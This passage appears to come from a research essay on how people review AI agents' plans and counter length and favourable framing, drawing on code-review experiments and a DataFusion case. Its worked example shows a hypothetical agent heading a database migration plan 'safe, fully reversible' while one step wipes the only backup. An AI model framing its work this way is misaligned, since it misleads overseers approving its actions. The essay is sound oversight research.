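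Finally, an agent can rewrite a plan in seconds, for example to state its assumptions or remove routine steps, whereas a human author might resent a third request. But the agent may drop a correct step or add a mistaken one each time, so the user has to read the whole plan again or rely on the agent's account of what changed.

### How strong is the case for each prediction?

The predictions have three grades of support. A well-supported prediction has evidence from more than one kind of material. A plausible one has support from at least one good experiment but assumes that plans resemble code in a way that hasn't been tested. A speculative one makes sense, but no experiment has measured the effect it predicts.

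The prediction about length is well supported for plans that are longer because they involve more work. Baum and colleagues found the effect in code with known defects, and Raz and Yaung found it in software designs. A likely reason, based on records from JPL and Lucent, is that people don't spend proportionally more time on long documents. This should also apply to plans, since nothing about a plan would make people read it more patiently. The size of the drop and the length at which it begins are unknown. For plans that are longer because they explain the same work more fully, the prediction is only plausible, because the extra text takes attention to read but may also contain a fact that reveals a mistake.

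People plausibly miss flaws more often when they have to combine distant steps to notice them. The swapped values in Baum and colleagues' experiment are good evidence for this in code, and steps in a plan depend on each other in much the same way. For example, step 20 may use a file that step 3 deleted. But the full prediction is that people miss these flaws more often than any other kind, and omissions may be even harder to notice. Ghosh and colleagues included a plan with a missing step, but did not design their experiment to compare types of flaw.

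The prediction that later steps get less scrutiny is also plausible, though the evidence is weaker. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, moving a file from first to last place clearly made one of two defects harder to find. The fatigue that Laitenberger and colleagues infer would have the same effect, but their data don't show which pages reviewers neglected. But unlike an alphabetical list of files, a plan usually ends with the steps that matter most to the user, such as making a payment or publishing a page. Some readers may go straight to those steps and pay the least attention to the middle of the plan. In a plan that fits on one screen, position may make no difference.

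The prediction about favorable summaries is speculative. Invented ratings changed how difficult people thought code was, and poor explanations made programmers worse at judging AI-written assertions. But an earlier reviewer's comment did not clearly distract people from other bugs, and none of these experiments recorded the questions people asked. The Cisco reviews are also inconclusive, because authors may have fixed their mistakes before reviewers saw the code. A favorable summary could do more harm with a plan than with a diff, since the reader has less to check it against, but it could also make a wary reader more suspicious.

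A favorable summary could change people's questions without making them miss more flaws, because it might already have answered some of those questions. To find out, an experimenter would have to plant flaws in the plan and count how many of the questions lead to one. If readers of the favorable summary ask fewer questions but find as many flaws, the summary has saved them time. If they ask about the schedule and the report's format but no longer ask what the agent has assumed, the summary has steered them away from the flaws.

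## Which review procedures could counter length and framing?

People who approve an agent's plan can choose how they read it, even though they can't control how the agent describes its work. Software teams and researchers have proposed several ways to make reviewers more thorough. Most tests of these methods concern code, and a few of the methods have never been tested.

### Checklists and guided reading

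A checklist reminds reviewers of faults they might not think of, such as a missing boundary check. Guided reading leads them through the material one piece at a time, with questions about each. Either could discourage people from skimming the later steps of a long plan.

The experiment in which 70 mostly novice reviewers did better under a higher cognitive load was designed to compare both methods with unaided review. The reviewers were developers at an outsourcing company in India, and they reviewed the same three jEdit changes that Baum and colleagues had used. One group had no help. A second group had a checklist of 18 questions, with at least one related to each defect. For the third group, the review tool highlighted one piece of code at a time and showed only the questions that applied to it.

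Neither the checklist nor guided reading clearly helped overall. The checklist group found more defects per hour in one of the larger changes. Guided reading seemed to help with the small change, but that result disappeared after the researchers adjusted for factors such as stress and reviewing time. Guided reading may have done harm in one larger change, and it added about half an hour to the experiment. The researchers suspect that strict guidance becomes overwhelming in a long review.

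The test was weak because participants found so few defects. On average, they found 12.5% of the defects in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the larger ones, compared with 59% and 35% in Baum's experiment. The 2.4% average is about one defect for every four participants. Many participants had trouble answering questions about what the code did, and a checklist can't make up for not understanding the code.

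Requirements documents are closer to plans than code is. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies of requirements inspections in which readers with a checklist did not find a significantly different number of defects from readers without one. Baum and colleagues report that a reading technique other researchers developed specifically for delocalized defects did not significantly raise the share of defects found, although it did raise the number found per hour in a later experiment.

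### Looking for one kind of flaw

A simpler method is to tell reviewers what kind of flaw to look for. Braz and colleagues tested this with 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. They reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users on a website and contained two security flaws. After a database error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

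| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper gives 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Braz and colleagues also write that people who looked for security problems were "eight times more likely" to find a flaw, but this is again an odds ratio. Across both flaws, those who looked found 54% and the others found 12%, so those who looked were about four and a half times as likely to find a flaw.

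That is still a large effect for one sentence of instruction. The checklists had no clear further effect, even the one written for these two flaws. But the instruction didn't give people knowledge they lacked. Most of those who still missed the outdated method said they didn't know enough about it. The researchers had also removed other faults from the code, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who focus on security miss other faults.

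An instruction such as "find every step that can't be undone" could counter framing if someone other than the author chooses it. Authors can also request a specific kind of feedback, and Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that changes with such requests were more likely to be merged, but then the author decides where reviewers look. In the closest test on AI-written plans, Ghosh and colleagues found that questions about assumptions worked better than what-if questions, but not clearly better than no questions. Instructions to find a specific kind of step remain untested on plans.

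### Changing the reading order

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and the list influences where people start. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli examined logs of 292 reviews at a software company. Reviewers began with the first listed file in 53% of them. The researchers concluded from interviews and a survey that a good order keeps related parts together and provides information before the reader needs it. If parts A and B are related and C is not, both A-B-C and C-A-B are better than A-C-B.

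The jEdit experiment tested this idea too. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants and got 50, so they may have missed a real benefit. Twenty-six participants rated the change in the worse order as the more complicated one, and 13 chose the change in the better order.

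Many developers would prefer an order other than alphabetical for the files in a review. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers in 67 countries for *Breaking the Alphabet*. Of those who rated alphabetical order, 10.2% called it optimal and 53.9% suboptimal. Asked what they would prefer, 489 described an order based on which files depend on which, 452 wanted files grouped by module or purpose, 405 wanted the most critical changes first, and only 19 wanted the author to choose the order.

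The survey is weaker evidence that alphabetical order causes missed bugs. Rahman and colleagues report that 63.9% were concerned about this, but most of them had answered "maybe". Of the 537 who followed alphabetical order, 42 said that file order had affected their ability to find bugs and 337 said it might have. People are also poor judges of this effect, since most participants in Fregnan's experiment denied that position had influenced them.

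Reviewers who don't go through files alphabetically follow different orders. *Breaking the Alphabet* cites research in which they often started with large changes, tests or files tied to the author's description, so the description may already influence what people read first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined 10,377 reviews whose comments were not in alphabetical file order and found that 20.6% went strictly from the largest change to the smallest. Most of these reviews had comments on only a few files, so the comments can easily follow that order by coincidence.

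An agent's plan usually lists steps in the order it will carry them out, which can put related steps far apart. A reader could instead start with a risky step and trace it back to the steps it relies on. Reading risky parts first has slightly better support than reading by dependency, because Fregnan and colleagues found that moving a file to the front clearly helped people find one of two defects. No experiment has tested either order on plans.

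Tools could also show which parts a reviewer has covered, as Rahman and colleagues suggest in their study of project histories. But in that study, files with more comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix, so reviewers should not treat a part marked as covered as proven sound.

### Limits on size and on open submissions

A size limit makes authors submit less at a time, and a limit on open submissions restricts how many changes one person can have waiting for review. Reviewers do better on small changes, but *The effects of change decomposition on code review* reported that splitting 100 lines in two did not help them find more defects.

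*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes what happened when Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, limited open submissions. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb believes most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to AI agents, often with little or no human review, so they took far more effort to review than to create.

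Contributors without permission to change the shared code may now have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts, so they have to choose what matters most. The project also asks agents not to submit work without meaningful human oversight, and closes pull requests more readily when questions go unanswered.

Lamb now requests changes much more often, but describes no fixed limit on length. One author submitted a change that added 1,526 lines and had long, obscure comments. Lamb asked the author to read those comments and restate them in their own words, and after several rounds 1,164 lines remained. Another change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191, and the shorter version showed much more clearly how the program's behavior would differ.

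Lamb chose these examples because they went well, and the account includes no count of defects. DataFusion also introduced several measures within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The number of open pull requests was still climbing in December. A limit of three also doesn't restrict the length of each submission, and might tempt people to put more into each one.

An AI agent can write a 40-step plan faster than anyone can read it. A user could allow only one plan to await approval at a time and send back any plan that is too long to follow. These limits might help people catch more flaws, but this is a guess.

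### Reading the author's summary last

A summary can't influence a judgment the reviewer has already made, so the reviewer could read the task and the content first, write down any objections, and only then open the author's summary.

Nobody appears to have tested procedures for countering length and framing in code review or on AI-written plans. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who receive a single AI recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which withholding information, or making people commit to a judgment before they saw the recommendation, reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three interventions meant to interrupt automatic acceptance failed to reduce bias.

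Delaying the summary could also make the review worse if only the summary states the task, as with the 50-euro limit in the online shop's change. The reviewer then needs to learn the task from another source, such as the owners' request. This is easier for someone approving a plan, because they often wrote the request. However, a plan's steps can also contain framing, as when "Safely remove outdated records" presents the deletion as harmless.

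The reviewer could also write down what a good solution should contain before reading the author's. Experienced reviewers seem to do something similar in their heads. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers do 25 reviews from their own work. The reviewers usually gathered context first, then compared the change with the solution they expected and with the one they considered ideal.

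The researchers sought out experienced people, many of them recommended as great reviewers, and did not measure what these reviewers missed. The study therefore doesn't show whether forming expectations made them good at reviewing. But unlike the other procedures, a written list of expectations can reveal omissions, because someone who has written "backup" will notice when a plan has none.

### A second summary from someone else

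A colleague who hasn't seen the author's summary could write a second one from the content alone, and the reviewer could then check the places where the two differ. NASA's rule that a colleague must paraphrase the document at an inspection has a similar purpose. No experiment seems to have tested a second summary.

In the closest test, by Spadini and colleagues, the earlier reviewer's comment pointed out a single bug and did not describe the whole change. A full summary might also falsely reassure people, because two readers can misunderstand a step in the same way.

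An AI reviewer could write the second summary in seconds, but an author's framing can sway AI reviewers too. Lamb has seen project members approve changes, seemingly only because an agent had approved them, and says this has harmed code quality.

### A 40-step plan to move a customer database

Suppose the online shop's owners ask an agent to move their customer database to a new provider. They want to lose no data and close the shop for no more than an hour. The agent returns 40 steps under the heading "A safe, fully reversible move".

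| Steps | What the agent proposes |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | List the data and back it up |
| 9–18 | Set up the new database and convert the records |
| 19–28 | Copy the data and compare the two databases |
| 29–35 | Connect the shop to the new database |
| 36–40 | Delete the old database and shut down its server |

The reviewer first hides the plan's heading, reads the owners' request and lists what the plan must contain. The list includes a backup outside the old server, a pause in new registrations during the copying, and a way to undo the move if something fails. The reviewer then reads all 40 steps once without stopping, before returning to steps 29 to 40, which affect customers or delete data, and the earlier steps they rely on. For example, step 38 wipes the old server, where step 6 stored the only backup.

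The reviewer divides the plan at points where the work can safely stop. After step 28, the shop still runs on the old database. After step 35, it runs on the new one, but the old one still exists. The three approvals therefore cover steps 1–28, 29–35 and 36–40. Dividing the plan before tracing the steps might have hidden the backup problem, because steps 6 and 38 belong to different approvals.

The reviewer goes through the plan again, looking only for ways to lose customer data. The agent will copy the records on Friday but won't connect the shop to the new database until Sunday, so anyone who registers on Saturday will be missing from it. The reviewer then asks what the agent has assumed in each of the five groups of steps. In step 14, the agent assumes that both databases store customers' credit in euros, but the old one uses cents. The check in step 27 wouldn't catch this because it compares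 only the number of records.

The reviewer requires the agent to state where the backup will be, when registrations will stop, and how it will compare the actual values in the records. The reviewer uncovers the heading only after reading the answers. The claim "fully reversible" is wrong as long as step 38 destroys the backup.

Before seeing the heading, the reviewer wrote down what would lead to refusal. Steps 29–35 need a comparison with no unexplained differences, and steps 36–40 need a backup that someone has successfully restored. If the agent can't explain how to return to the old database, the reviewer refuses the whole plan. Here, the agent corrects the steps and receives approval for steps 1–28 only.

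In the table of costs, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, whether or not it found one. "Observed" means people have been seen doing it. The times are estimates.

| Action | Minutes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and list what the plan must contain | 8 | Forming expectations: observed in code review. Writing them down: conjecture |
| Read all 40 steps once, at 15 seconds each | 10 | Observed in experiments with code |
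| Trace steps 29–40 back, at one minute each | 12 | Tested on code, with mixed results |
| Divide the plan and return for two later approvals | 10 | Splitting: tested on code, no clear gain in defects found. Approval in stages: conjecture |
| Look for ways to lose data, at 30 seconds a step | 20 | Tested on code for security flaws, with a large gain |
| Question the assumptions in five groups of steps | 15 | Tested on AI-written plans, no clear gain over no questions |
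| Request details and read the corrected steps | 10 | Observed in practice at DataFusion |
| Read the agent's heading and compare it with the notes | 3 | Conjecture |
| Apply the conditions for refusal | 2 | Conjecture |
| **Total for the reviewer** | **90** | The combination is untested |
| Optional second summary by a colleague | 30 | Conjecture |

The evidence for an uninterrupted first reading comes from two eye-tracking studies cited in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. People who spent longer looking over all the code before studying the details found defects faster, although they may simply have been better reviewers.

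Ninety minutes is three times as long as Baum's participants spent on their first large change, and it would be excessive for a plan that is easy to undo. A reviewer with half an hour could make the list and look for ways the plan could lose data, which together take 28 minutes. The search has the strongest experimental support, and the list helps catch omissions. These two steps could still reveal the problem with the backup and the missing Saturday customers, but the reviewer would probably miss the confusion between cents and euros.
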